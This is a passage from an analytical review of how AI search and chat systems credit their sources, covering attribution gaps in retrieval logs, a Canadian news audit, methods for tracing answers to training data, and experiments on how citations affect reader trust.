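| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no logged pages | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

Across all the models, 30% of answers had no citation. Slightly more than half of these (2,179 of 4,170) also had an empty search log, so there was no retrieved page to credit. Strauss and colleagues count answering without a search as a form of exploitation, since the model relies on what it learned from other people's pages in training. That seems too harsh for some requests, such as writing a short story, which a model can do without a web page. Answers about games, fantasy and creative writing lacked citations 40% of the time.

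### The estimate of three uncited pages

The answers differed in topic and length, so the team used a statistical model to compare the companies on equal terms. It has two stages. The first estimates the chance that an answer has any gap at all. The second estimates how many pages are uncited when there is a gap. Multiplying the two gives the expected gap:

E[gap] = P(gap > 0) × E[gap | gap > 0]

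The team applied this to a standard current-affairs question with five logged pages and a 2,089-character answer. The table's middle column is the expected gap divided by the chance of a gap.

| | Chance of any gap | Uncited pages if there is a gap | Expected gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 1.7 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 70.3% | 4.3 | 3.04 |
| Sonar | 99.3% | 3.1 | 3.12 |

Sonar's estimate is lower than its median gap of 5 because Sonar usually retrieved ten pages, not five. Gemini's estimate is harder to interpret because the first stage ignores the number of logged pages. The 70.3% therefore reflects Gemini's many answers with empty logs, even though the standard question is supposed to have five pages. When Gemini retrieved five pages and cited none of them, the gap was five.

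Strauss and colleagues also state that gaps for shopping questions were 76% larger than for other categories. That figure appears to come from the first stage, in which the odds of having any gap were 76% higher for shopping than for software questions. The predicted gaps differ much less. For Gemini, they are 3.51 pages for shopping and 2.89 for software. For Sonar, the shopping gap is slightly smaller than the software gap.

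### Citation efficiency

Strauss and colleagues also estimated how many more citations a model gives for each extra page it retrieves, which they call citation efficiency. Two models answered each question, so the team compared the difference in their citations with the difference in their logged pages, adjusting for topic, answer length and the opposing model. Citation efficiency ranged from 0.19 for one version of Sonar Pro to 0.45 for two versions of Sonar Reasoning. At 0.45, ten extra pages would bring four or five extra citations. Because models from the same company varied so much, the team concludes that poor crediting is a design choice, not a technical limit.

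That may be right, but the measure doesn't isolate one model's behavior. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.43, close to the top, although the two Gemini models together gave citations in only 196 of their 2,394 answers. For example, suppose Gemini retrieves four pages for each of two questions and cites nothing. Its rival retrieves four pages and cites two on the first question, then retrieves ten and cites five on the second. The rival's lead is zero pages and two citations on the first question, and six pages and five citations on the second. Its lead grows by three citations and six pages, so the calculation gives 3/6 = 0.5, although only the rival cited anything.

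The GPT-4o scores suggest the same problem. These models cited nearly every page in their logs, so each extra logged page should have added roughly one citation, but their scores were between 0.25 and 0.43.

### Pages that deserve no credit

Counting every logged page as relevant inflates the gap between relevant and cited pages if some logged pages contributed nothing to the answer. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, through the API. On average, the model retrieved 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages its search ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Many of the lower-ranked pages may have matched the question poorly or repeated what a cited page already covered.

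Some pages only help the model find other pages. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sent to the browser between March and July 2026. In its GPT-5.4 Thinking setting, ChatGPT ran about 12 searches per answer, and the later ones were narrower and more often limited to a particular website. An early result could have led the model to a better page without contributing a fact to the answer. It is debatable whether such a page deserves a citation.

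One possible correction, counting only pages that the system opened, would leave out many that the answer relied on. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that all five systems it checked cited mostly from search results, without opening the pages. Search results can include text from a page, so a model can use a source it never opened.

### Logs that leave pages out

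A company can also make the gap look smaller by leaving uncited pages out of the log. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did this. GPT-4o's logs matched its citations almost perfectly, yet 7% of the pages it cited were missing from the logs. The team also saw far more visited sites when they briefly tried search in OpenAI's own app. They acknowledge that the model might instead have recalled the missing 7% from training.

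The API may explain why GPT-4o showed little or no gap between pages retrieved and pages cited. In *Getting the real sources from API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that the API returned only the addresses that appeared in the answer, while ChatGPT in the browser showed more. Agent Ecosystem Testing, a developer's test project, found that the API for OpenAI's search-preview models had no field listing all the pages consulted. Search Arena used models from that series, so its log for GPT-4o may have listed only cited pages, which would leave almost no gap to measure.

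This would also explain why the share of GPT-4o answers with no search (24%) is so close to the share with no citation (25%). If the log lists only cited pages, an answer that cites nothing looks as if the model never searched.

OpenAI's newer API can return the full list of retrieved pages on request, and ChatGPT's website also sends them to the browser. Measurements from 2026 show a much larger gap between the number of pages retrieved and the number cited.

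| Model or setting | Where measured | Average pages retrieved | Average pages cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | ChatGPT website | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | ChatGPT website | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | ChatGPT website | 73.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | ChatGPT website | 23.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | API | 25.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | API | 26 | 3 |

The last row is from Chen and Koudas, and the others are from Jiang and colleagues. The gaps in the website figures are approximate because the cited pages include supporting pages attached to a citation, which a reader may not see separately, while the retrieved pages exclude them. The two Instant settings with the most data, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, have 20 answers to each of the same 80 questions, but the other two website settings cover only about 30 questions.

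In the API test of GPT-5.4 nano, all 22,315 cited addresses appeared in the log, so the test showed no sign of the 2025 mismatch. The model's attribution gap was about 23 pages, compared with 0.18 for GPT-4o a year earlier. The models and questions changed, but a difference this large probably comes mainly from fuller logs. OpenAI would go from the best of the three companies to the worst by disclosing more, if the attribution gap were the only measure.

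### Gemini's 92%

Strauss and colleagues counted a citation only if it appeared in the text of the answer, as a link or a number that led to a logged source. But an API can also return sources in a separate data field, which an app may show as a list, as links or not at all.

*System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, October 2026) examined 120 answers that Gemini 3 Flash gave with search turned on. The text of 97.5% of them had no web address or bracketed citation, yet a separate field held 1,311 source attributions, about 11 per answer. Perplexity's answers had no citation in the text 99.7% of the time, but 120 of them came with 711 attributions in the separate field. Most of the questions in this part of the study asked for sources, so the number of attributions may be higher than usual.

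Studies of the same company can reach opposite results depending on what they count as a citation. Chen and Koudas counted links in the answer and found none in 95.8% of Perplexity's answers. Strauss and colleagues also counted numbered references and found that only 11% of answers had no citation. The studies used different questions and dates, but Perplexity is unlikely to have almost stopped crediting its sources.

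A similar explanation probably accounts for part of Gemini's 92%. About 34% of its answers had no logged pages, which leaves 58% with logged pages but no valid citation in the text. Chen and Koudas describe Gemini's search data as a list of the sources it used rather than everything it found. If the 2025 logs came from the same kind of list, the audit counted pages as read but not credited even though Google had supplied them to the developer as sources.

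The 92% figure still describes a weakness in the text, because a list of sources doesn't show which sentence each one supports. It is weaker evidence about what people saw. Search Arena's screen had expandable lists of references as well as inline links, so some users may have seen sources that the audit counted as missing. OpenAI gives developers who use its search tool the position of each citation in the text and requires their apps to show inline citations as prominent, clickable links. With any API, readers see a source in a separate field only if the app displays it.

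Later studies found a smaller share of answers without citations than the 30% in Search Arena. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which tested ten models from five companies, found no citations in 7.2% of 112,000 answers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found none in 8.8% of 2,848 answers from four search services. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit using mental health questions, the share was 19.8% for answers through APIs and 7.3% for the companies' own products. Most of the uncited API answers came from a small GPT model that searched for only half of its questions. The lower rates don't establish that crediting improved, because these studies used different questions and counting rules from Search Arena. *Sources of Truth* does show that testing through an API can make a company's citations look much worse than the ones its users see.

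### What the reader loses

Without a link, readers have to find a source for the claim themselves. This is easy if the claim is about a country's capital, but much harder if it is a figure from an obscure report. Asking the system again may not turn up the same source. When Chen and Koudas repeated questions on the same day, only 15% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in either run appeared in both. Jiang and colleagues ran each question 20 times on ChatGPT's website and found that more than 40% of the pages retrieved appeared only once.

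When sources are missing, readers also can't tell how much evidence an answer drew on. As in the drug-safety example, a single link looks the same whether the system found only that page or also found several others that disagreed with it. A longer list does not always mean stronger evidence, since ten pages can all repeat one press release.

The omissions may also follow a pattern. Among pages with the same search rank, Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT was more likely to cite companies' own pages and much less likely to cite comparisons or Reddit threads. Someone choosing an internet provider could get an answer that drew on customers' complaints but linked mostly to providers' websites. The data show that the visible links are a poor guide to the range of pages the system found, but not whether the uncited complaints influenced the answer.

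### A standard search log

Strauss and colleagues propose that every company record searches in the same format. Each retrieved page would carry an identifier and the relevance score the search software gave it, from the search through to the final answer. The identifier is usually a hash, a short code computed from the page's address or file. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, could provide the format.

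An outsider could then list the retrieved pages and compare the scores of those the answer cited with the scores of those it didn't. A publisher could compute the codes for its own addresses and count how often they appeared, which would help it negotiate payment. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want policymakers to require full retrieval logs in AI transparency rules. One of the team, Tim O'Reilly, founded a publishing company that could benefit from such rules. But Kochetkov (2026) writes in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that "credit cannot be claimed for a use that cannot be observed," so publishers do need some evidence of this kind.

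An accurate log would prove that the system retrieved a page for a particular answer, but not that the page influenced the answer. Proving influence would take experiments like those with altered passages. A high relevance score wouldn't be enough, because the search software assigns it before the model writes anything. If the page's identifier came only from its address, the log also wouldn't show which version of the page the model received.

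A standard format wouldn't ensure that a log is complete, because the company that runs the search also writes the log. Outsiders could catch some omissions, such as a cited page that the log doesn't list. A publisher might also find a visit in its own server records that the log left out, though this check wouldn't work if the company used text it had stored earlier.

Search logs also can't record what a model learned in training. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand the question hadn't mentioned, none of the cited pages named it. They attribute this to the model's memory, but the name could also have come from a retrieved page that the answer didn't cite. If a log preserved the text of the retrieved pages and none of them named the brand, memory would be the more likely source. If one did, the name could have come from either that page or memory.

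A regulator that set targets for the attribution gap could make citations less precise, because the easiest way to close the gap is to cite every retrieved page, including the irrelevant ones. Miroyan and colleagues found that Search Arena's users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones, so a company might lose little by doing this. Keeping the log separate from the answer avoids this problem, because auditors can see every retrieved page while readers see only the useful links.

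The companies' current records differ too much for a fair comparison. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* notes that OpenAI's API records searches and opened pages as separate actions, while Anthropic's returns the text of search results in encrypted form. Gemini's deep research mode exposes no browsing steps. Strauss and colleagues expect companies to resist fuller disclosure without some protection from liability, but they think customers in law, medicine and finance might pay more for systems whose sources they can trace.

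## Canadian news audit: knowledge from training with no source named

When a model answers from its training, the search log is empty, so no one can use it to trace whose work the answer draws on. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University measured how often models name a source in such answers by asking models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. For stories from the models' training period, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge, and 92% of those gave no source. In a second test, with search on, 52% of responses linked to a Canadian news site but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

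### Before and after the training cutoff

For each day from January 2024 to mid-February 2026, Bridgman and Owen took the two English stories and one French story covered by the most national outlets. A language model turned each headline into a question that named no outlet. One question was why Rachel Notley had stepped down as leader of Alberta's New Democrats. Each company's cheaper model and its flagship answered every question, for 18,134 responses in all.

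A model's training data stops at a cutoff date. Among the cheaper models, this date ranged from May 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to February 2025 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so Claude could have learned about a December 2024 story in training but GPT-5-mini could not. If the models were only guessing from the questions, they should have done about equally well on stories from before and after their cutoffs.

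Accuracy fell from 37% to 11% for the cheaper models and from 48% to 7% for the flagships on stories from after their training cutoffs. Bridgman and Owen describe the 37% and 48% as shares of the responses that showed knowledge. As shares of all responses, they would be about 28% and 36%, so the drop would still be large. It came at each model's own cutoff, so harder stories in later months can't easily explain it.

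This is good evidence that the models had learned about the earlier stories in training. The 74% figure is less reliable, because the grading counted vague or hedged answers as partial knowledge and the questions revealed a lot about each story.

| Cheaper model | At least partial knowledge, stories before cutoff | Same, stories after cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 72% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 68% |
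| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 7% |

GPT-5-mini scored 72% on stories it could not have read. It attributed Calgary's June 2024 water crisis to flash flooding, but a broken water main caused it. It also stated that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates that month, when the bank had cut them. Some answers about earlier stories were probably made up too and had no source to credit, so the 92% overstates how often a model used someone's reporting without saying so.

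The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI News Audit* (2026), a policy memo on the same research, gives a lower figure of 82%. That is the share of all responses to pre-cutoff stories that gave no source, including responses that showed no knowledge of the story. Together, the figures imply that models mentioned a source in 8% of the responses that showed knowledge and about 46% of those that didn't. Many of the mentions in the second group were suggestions to check an outlet such as CBC News, which were most common in Claude's responses. About two-thirds of the responses that mentioned a source showed no knowledge of the story, so a mention was a poor sign of where an answer came from.

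### Was Canadian journalism the source?

Bridgman and Owen argue that Canadian reporting is the most plausible source of the models' knowledge of these stories, since most were domestic and many got little coverage abroad. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the models' behavior whether the knowledge came from that reporting or from wire copy, Wikipedia or other text about the same events.

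The audit's choice of stories makes it harder to tell where a model learned about them. The stories that the most outlets covered are also the most likely to have a Wikipedia entry and many copies of an agency report. One question concerned Canada's two-year cap on international student admissions. The government announced the cap, so a model could have learned about it from official documents rather than news coverage.

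Wikipedia's account of a Canadian event may depend on newspaper reports. A model that learned about the event from Wikipedia would then depend on those reports indirectly, and it's unclear whether it should cite Wikipedia, the newspapers or both.

A better test would use details that only one outlet published, such as a quotation from its own interview. Bridgman and Owen had Claude pick out such details for their second test, but the articles in that test appeared after every model's training cutoff. If a model could supply such details from older articles without search, that would be much stronger evidence that it had learned from the outlet's reporting, though perhaps through a copy of it.

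### AI as grader

Bridgman and Owen used AI, mainly Claude, at every stage of the project, and say they reviewed all the code and text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the responses, including those from OpenAI's own models. Bridgman and Owen reviewed 100 of the grades by hand and had Alibaba's Qwen3.5 grade all the responses again.

The two graders agreed closely on whether a response gave a source (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less on knowledge (0.70) and least on accuracy (0.49). So the finding that models rarely gave sources is more reliable than the findings about what they knew. The cutoff comparison relies on the accuracy grades, but random grading errors would tend to hide a drop in accuracy rather than create one. Errors that both graders made would not show up in these scores.

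### Links without names

The second test used 140 articles published in February 2026 by seven Canadian outlets. Simple software rules, not an AI grader, counted the names and links. In the version closest to ordinary use, the question gave only the topic and didn't ask for sources.

Gemini and ChatGPT differed in opposite directions from the averages of 52% for links and 28% for names. Gemini linked to a Canadian news site in 69% of its responses but named a Canadian source in only 2%, while ChatGPT linked in 29% and named one in 54%. These figures come from the cheaper models. Bridgman and Owen report that a small trial of the flagship models found no significant differences from the cheaper ones, but their result for Canadian links (p < 0.001) contradicts this, so the 52% average may not apply to the flagships.

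A link without the outlet's name can understate how much a sentence relies on that outlet's reporting, depending partly on how the app displays the link. Readers can see the name without clicking if "cbc.ca" appears beside the sentence, but most won't learn whose reporting they are reading if the link is only a number. The audit collected its data through APIs, so it can't show how often apps display links in each of these ways.

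How much credit a news outlet deserves also depends on what the answer used from its article. A central bank's interest rate can be reported with little credit to any one newspaper, but an outlet whose own interviews are used deserves more than a numbered citation at the end of a sentence. The share of responses that covered some of an article's distinctive content, such as its findings or the people in it, ranged from 54% for ChatGPT to 81% for Gemini.

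The software accepted links to any of 76 Canadian news domains, so an accepted link could also credit the wrong newsroom. The models named the outlet that had published the test article in only 1% to 16% of responses. Some of the rest may have credited another outlet that had covered the same story independently. In a separate check, Claude's consumer app gave details from the Toronto Star's report on a cancelled condo project but credited Toronto Life, a free secondary source, instead of the Star.

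### Naming a source on request

Bridgman and Owen report that naming rates rose to between 74% and 97% "when prompted", and conclude that leaving names out is a design choice. But those rates come from questions that both asked for sources and named the outlet, as is clearer from the memo. One question asked about the Toronto Star's recent reporting on condo cancellations at suburban malls, so a model could be counted as naming the source by repeating "Toronto Star" from the question.

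| Model | Linked to a Canadian news site, topic question | Linked, outlet named and sources requested | Named the outlet, outlet named and sources requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% | 86% |
| Claude | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| Gemini | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Grok | 45% | 91% | 74% |

Claude and Gemini named the outlet far more often than they did with the topic question, but they linked to Canadian sites no more often. At least 33% of Claude's responses and 26% of Gemini's must have named the outlet without linking to any Canadian news site. The models can clearly name an outlet, but these rates don't show that they can identify the right one without help. In the 2025 broadcasters' study, which raised a similar doubt, Gemini was told to use a particular outlet's work and often credited that outlet without a matching link.

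Without search, a model can only cite sources from memory. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on questions about scientific papers. The model scored 93% for accuracy, but none of its citations matched the one paper the scoring accepted for each question, though another paper might also have supported the answer. On questions based on Wikipedia, 23% of its citations supported the answer. Wikipedia titles are usually the name of the subject, so a model can often guess them.

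Training can improve a model's citations. Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, further on documents labeled with their titles, and added practice questions that went from a title to its facts and from a fact to its title. Citation precision on the scientific questions was 32.6%, compared with 2.4% with the titles alone. The model had learned which document contains a fact, which helps a reader check it, but it could still have learned that fact from a different document.

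Asking a model whether it answered from memory doesn't establish where the answer came from either. Afendulev and colleagues reversed nearly all of two models' reports about this by adjusting the models' internal states after they had answered. Even a reliable report that an answer came from memory wouldn't identify the newspaper the model had learned it from.

### Matching an answer to the training data

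Another approach is to search the training data itself. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace looks for wording that an answer shares with it. For one OLMo model, that means searching 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

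1. Find the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. A passage can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight.

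The first step is fast because the tool keeps an alphabetical index of the training data, with an entry for the text starting at each position. As in a dictionary, it can go straight to where a passage would be and compare it with the entries on either side. A typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

The second step multiplies together how common each token is:

P(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

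The passages with the lowest product of token frequencies are kept. Five tokens that each make up 1% of all text give 10⁻¹⁰, while three that each make up 0.001% give 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter passage ranks higher because its tokens are rarer.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace found that wording in the training data, and the reader could open a matching document to see its context and often its web address. The document can help the reader check the claim, but the match doesn't show that it caused the answer. Thousands of pages may give the same fact in other words, and the model could have learned it from any of them. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes, or even as citations or supporting evidence. A page can contain the matching words and still call the claim false.

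Others have been less careful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, shows matches for a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, including "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The survey calls the process "identification and attribution of memorised content". But many biographies could contain that phrase, and a match doesn't show which of them, if any, the model memorized.

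Even a long exact match is not conclusive evidence that a passage was in a model's training data. According to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), a model can finish a passage word for word even if the passage fails the usual test, which looks for runs of tokens shared with the training data.

Matching can also miss the real source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed items in code and tested whether OLMoTrace could find the original. For passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 points below their own method, because each new name interrupted the match. Models often paraphrase, and a paraphrased news report would probably cause the same problem.

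For most commercial models, outsiders can't run such a search at all, because the training data is private. The companies could run it themselves.

### Estimating a document's influence

Influence methods ask what would change if the model had never seen a document. In principle,

influence = error without the document − error with it

where the error measures how unlikely the model finds the answer. A positive result means that the document made the answer more likely. Computing this exactly would mean retraining the model once for every document, so researchers estimate it. A common approach compares how training on the document would adjust the model with how training on the answer would.

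Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues directly tested these estimates in *Under the Influence* (November 2026). They trained small models with and without the sentences that connect a fact's two parts, such as Warsaw and Poland. For facts that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, they checked whether three influence methods could find the sentences. At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26%.

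With one leading method, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, such as Paris without France. Some of these may have helped, since a model can learn about Paris from sentences that don't mention France. But a reader who saw one listed as the source for "Paris is the capital of France" would reasonably think it stated the fact.

The retraining also suggests that some facts may have no source that deserves the credit. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the tested facts, and it lost only 261 of them when the relevant sentences were removed. It may have learned the others from indirect evidence or guessed them, though the filter could also have missed some sentences. The models were tiny by current standards, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial models.

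Different tracing methods also give different answers. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on models of up to eight billion parameters. They checked how well one method's scores predicted which of two training examples another method would rank higher. When they compared word-overlap methods with influence-type methods, the predictions were right no more than about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make.

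Researchers continue to develop methods for tracing a model's answers to its training data. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model to make an answer more or less likely, then measure which training examples it predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods, but call the underlying question "a fundamental open problem".

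### When added credit is false credit

If regulators required a named source for every news answer, including answers drawn from training, a company could ask the model for its source, but the model might name an outlet that was only plausible. The company could instead search for matching text and credit a page that only shared a phrase with the answer. It could also use an influence method and credit a page that didn't state the fact. In each case, an answer that had understated its link to a source could now overstate its link to the wrong one, and readers would have no way to tell.

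A rule meant to help newsrooms would probably benefit well-known outlets most, because credit, and perhaps money, could go to the outlets that models name most often. In the first test, models named CBC News as a source 238 times, the Toronto Star 10 times and the Montreal Gazette once. Grok accounted for 95% of all such credits. The count includes answers about events after the cutoff, which the models could not have learned about in training.

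A safer approach is to add the label that Wallat and colleagues proposed for answers from memory, and to list pages for checking the answer separately, without presenting them as its origin. Companies can also disclose their training data as a whole. As Huang and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Canadian publishers could learn from a sufficiently detailed summary whether a company had used their archives. The summary wouldn't identify whose reporting lay behind a particular sentence, but the company could write it without guessing.

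## Trust experiments: how wrong citations change what readers believe

How much a wrong citation harms readers depends on whether it changes what they believe or do. Two experiments from spring 2024 tested this by showing people AI-written answers with good links, bad links or no links. In both, people trusted answers slightly more when the answers had links. In the larger experiment, bad links reduced that extra trust little or not at all. In the smaller one, people trusted answers with irrelevant citations less than answers with relevant ones, but it is unclear whether they trusted them more than answers with no citations.

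### Citations drawn at random

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes the smaller experiment, in which 303 people recruited online each asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, the team cut each one to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and others saw five. The team found the citations by searching Google for the finished answer and taking the top results. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the software replaced these results with pages from other participants' questions, so a question about the Moon might come with a page about cooking.

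Even the relevant citations came from a search run after the model had finished writing, and the team did not check whether the pages supported the answers. The experiment therefore compares on-topic pages with off-topic ones, a cruder difference than most of the differences the audits found.

| Citations shown | Answers rated | Average trust (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
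| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust by 0.37 points, and five raised it no more than one did. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues found that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

According to the abstract of the published version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, the increase in trust held "even when the citations were random". The evidence for this is weak. The only direct comparison between random citations and no citations covers answers whose citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

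Across all answers, the adjusted results give an indirect estimate that random citations added about 0.13 points compared with none, because relevant citations added 0.39 and random ones scored 0.27 lower than that. The raw averages suggest a larger gain. Answers with citations averaged 0.41 points more than those without, and 44% of the people who saw citations got random ones. If random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, relevant citations must have added about 0.52 and random ones about 0.26. Ding and colleagues did not test the difference between random citations and none for statistical significance. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Random citations may have raised trust a little, but the study doesn't establish that they did.

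Readers trusted random citations less than relevant ones, but it is hard to see how most of them could have noticed the difference. The citations appeared as bare numbers, so random and relevant ones looked the same unless participants moved the mouse over a number to see the page's address. They did this for about one cited answer in ten.

Ratings averaged 0.27 points lower with random citations, and lower trust in the answers that people checked does not seem to explain the whole difference. Those answers would have had to lose about 2.7 points, but they averaged only 0.6 points below cited answers as a whole. Some participants may have become wary after an early check. The people who got random citations may also have been slightly harsher raters by chance, which is plausible with groups of 87 and 110.

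### Whether checking lowers trust

Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and they trusted the answers they checked less than the others. A check meant only moving the mouse over a citation number, so some may have been accidental. Of the people who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. This may be because five citations give readers more to look at, or because the mouse is more likely to cross one by accident.

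Ding and colleagues describe this result as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which sounds as if checking caused the decrease. Distrust may instead have led to the checking, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. The team's own theory also predicts this, since it draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's work, in which trusting someone means monitoring them less.

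The pattern could arise even if checking had no effect. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 of 100 answers look doubtful and get a rating of 6, while the other 80 look fine and get 8.5. Readers check ten of the doubtful answers and four of the others, and no check changes a rating. The checked answers then average 6.7 and the unchecked ones 8.2. The gap of 1.5 points comes entirely from which answers readers chose to check.

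The team also looked at how participants rated the next three answers after checking a citation. Trust did not fall significantly, even among people whose citations were random. This is some evidence against a lasting effect, though a check could still have lowered trust in the answer the person was reading at the time. To test that, researchers would need to choose at random which readers see the page's address.

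A later study also suggests that doubtful people check more. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded the pages people opened. Not counting other AI tools, 82 people opened at least one web page for every question, and 63 never opened any. People who trusted chatbots less in general were more likely to open web pages, but people were no more likely to open them when the chatbot was wrong.

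Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the task, so a bad experience with the chatbot could have lowered it. But so many people either always checked or never did, which suggests that habit mattered more than any particular answer. All the answers came with working links, so the study is not a replication of the citation experiments. Those links also accounted for only 1% of the ordinary pages participants opened.

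### One bad link in an AI Overview

The larger experiment, reported in Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), had 4,927 participants and ran from March 20 to April 2, 2024. Li and Aral registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which left them less room to pick favorable results afterwards. They recruited participants to match the US adult population by age, gender and ethnicity, but only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of US adults.

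Each participant read answers to the same nine searches, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. The answers came from an early version of Google's AI Overviews. One group of 814 saw them without links, and another of 785 saw them with links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The trust score was the average of these five ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

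Li and Aral made the invalid links by replacing one link in an answer with a bad one. The replacement was broken for five of the searches and opened an irrelevant page for two. Each person in the group with links saw altered versions of three of these seven answers, chosen at random, and the originals of the other four. Li and Aral left the remaining two searches out of this comparison because Google's own answers and links were already faulty.

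| Comparison | Change in trust (1–7 scale) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links instead of no links | +0.091 | 0.020 |
| One invalid link instead of all valid | −0.021 | 0.014 |
| Broken links only | −0.021 | 0.017 |
| Irrelevant links only | −0.009 | 0.066 |

The first row averages over answers with valid and invalid links. Together, the first two rows imply that valid links raised trust by about 0.10 points and that answers with one invalid link still gained about 0.08. The difference was not statistically significant. Even if an invalid link reduced trust by 0.05 points, which is near the largest loss consistent with the data, about half the gain would remain.

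The evidence is much weaker for irrelevant links, which are closer to the errors found in audits of whether sources support the claims that cite them. The standard error was 0.066, so an irrelevant link could have lowered trust by more than 0.1 points, enough to cancel the whole gain. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". Their results support this fairly well for a broken link among valid ones, but don't rule out that readers reacted to irrelevant pages.

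Participants would have noticed a broken link only by clicking on it, and the experiment doesn't show how many clicked. Participants who were shown links made about 0.3 more clicks per page and spent six seconds longer on each page, but the count included clicks anywhere on the page, not just on links.

A more realistic example comes from the bad links that Google itself supplied. When the search was about government policy to fight inflation, the answer included measures for fighting deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article about deflation. Links significantly increased trust in this answer, although a careful reader could have noticed the mistake from the cited article's title.

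People who know a subject may find it easier to spot an irrelevant source. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), researchers described their thoughts as they worked, and one said of a reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." Li and Aral studied members of the public and found that links raised trust more among those without a college degree.

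The effects in both experiments were small. The gain of 0.09 points was 1.5% of the range of Li and Aral's scale, and the gain from one citation in the smaller experiment was about 4% of the range. Both experiments took place before most people had seen many AI answers in search results. Readers might react differently now, although Li and Aral found that links had a similar effect on people who used AI often and those who didn't.

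### Showing the system's confidence

Another 817 people in Li and Aral's experiment saw answers that had no links but were highlighted in green for high confidence and orange for low, the colors of Gemini's double-check button. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points compared with plain text. Li and Aral report that trust fell whether the system's confidence was high or low.

The experiment can't show the effect of high confidence alone, because nobody saw answers with only green highlighting. Each answer had either both colors or only orange, and trust was 0.338 points lower with only orange. If half the answers were of each kind, highlighting in both colors would have had almost no effect on trust (−0.157 + 0.338/2 = +0.01), so most of the loss of trust probably came from the answers with only orange.

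Some of that loss of trust may have been justified, since Li and Aral used orange for claims that conflicted with other evidence online, and a warning should lower trust in disputed claims.

### How far trust is from the evidence

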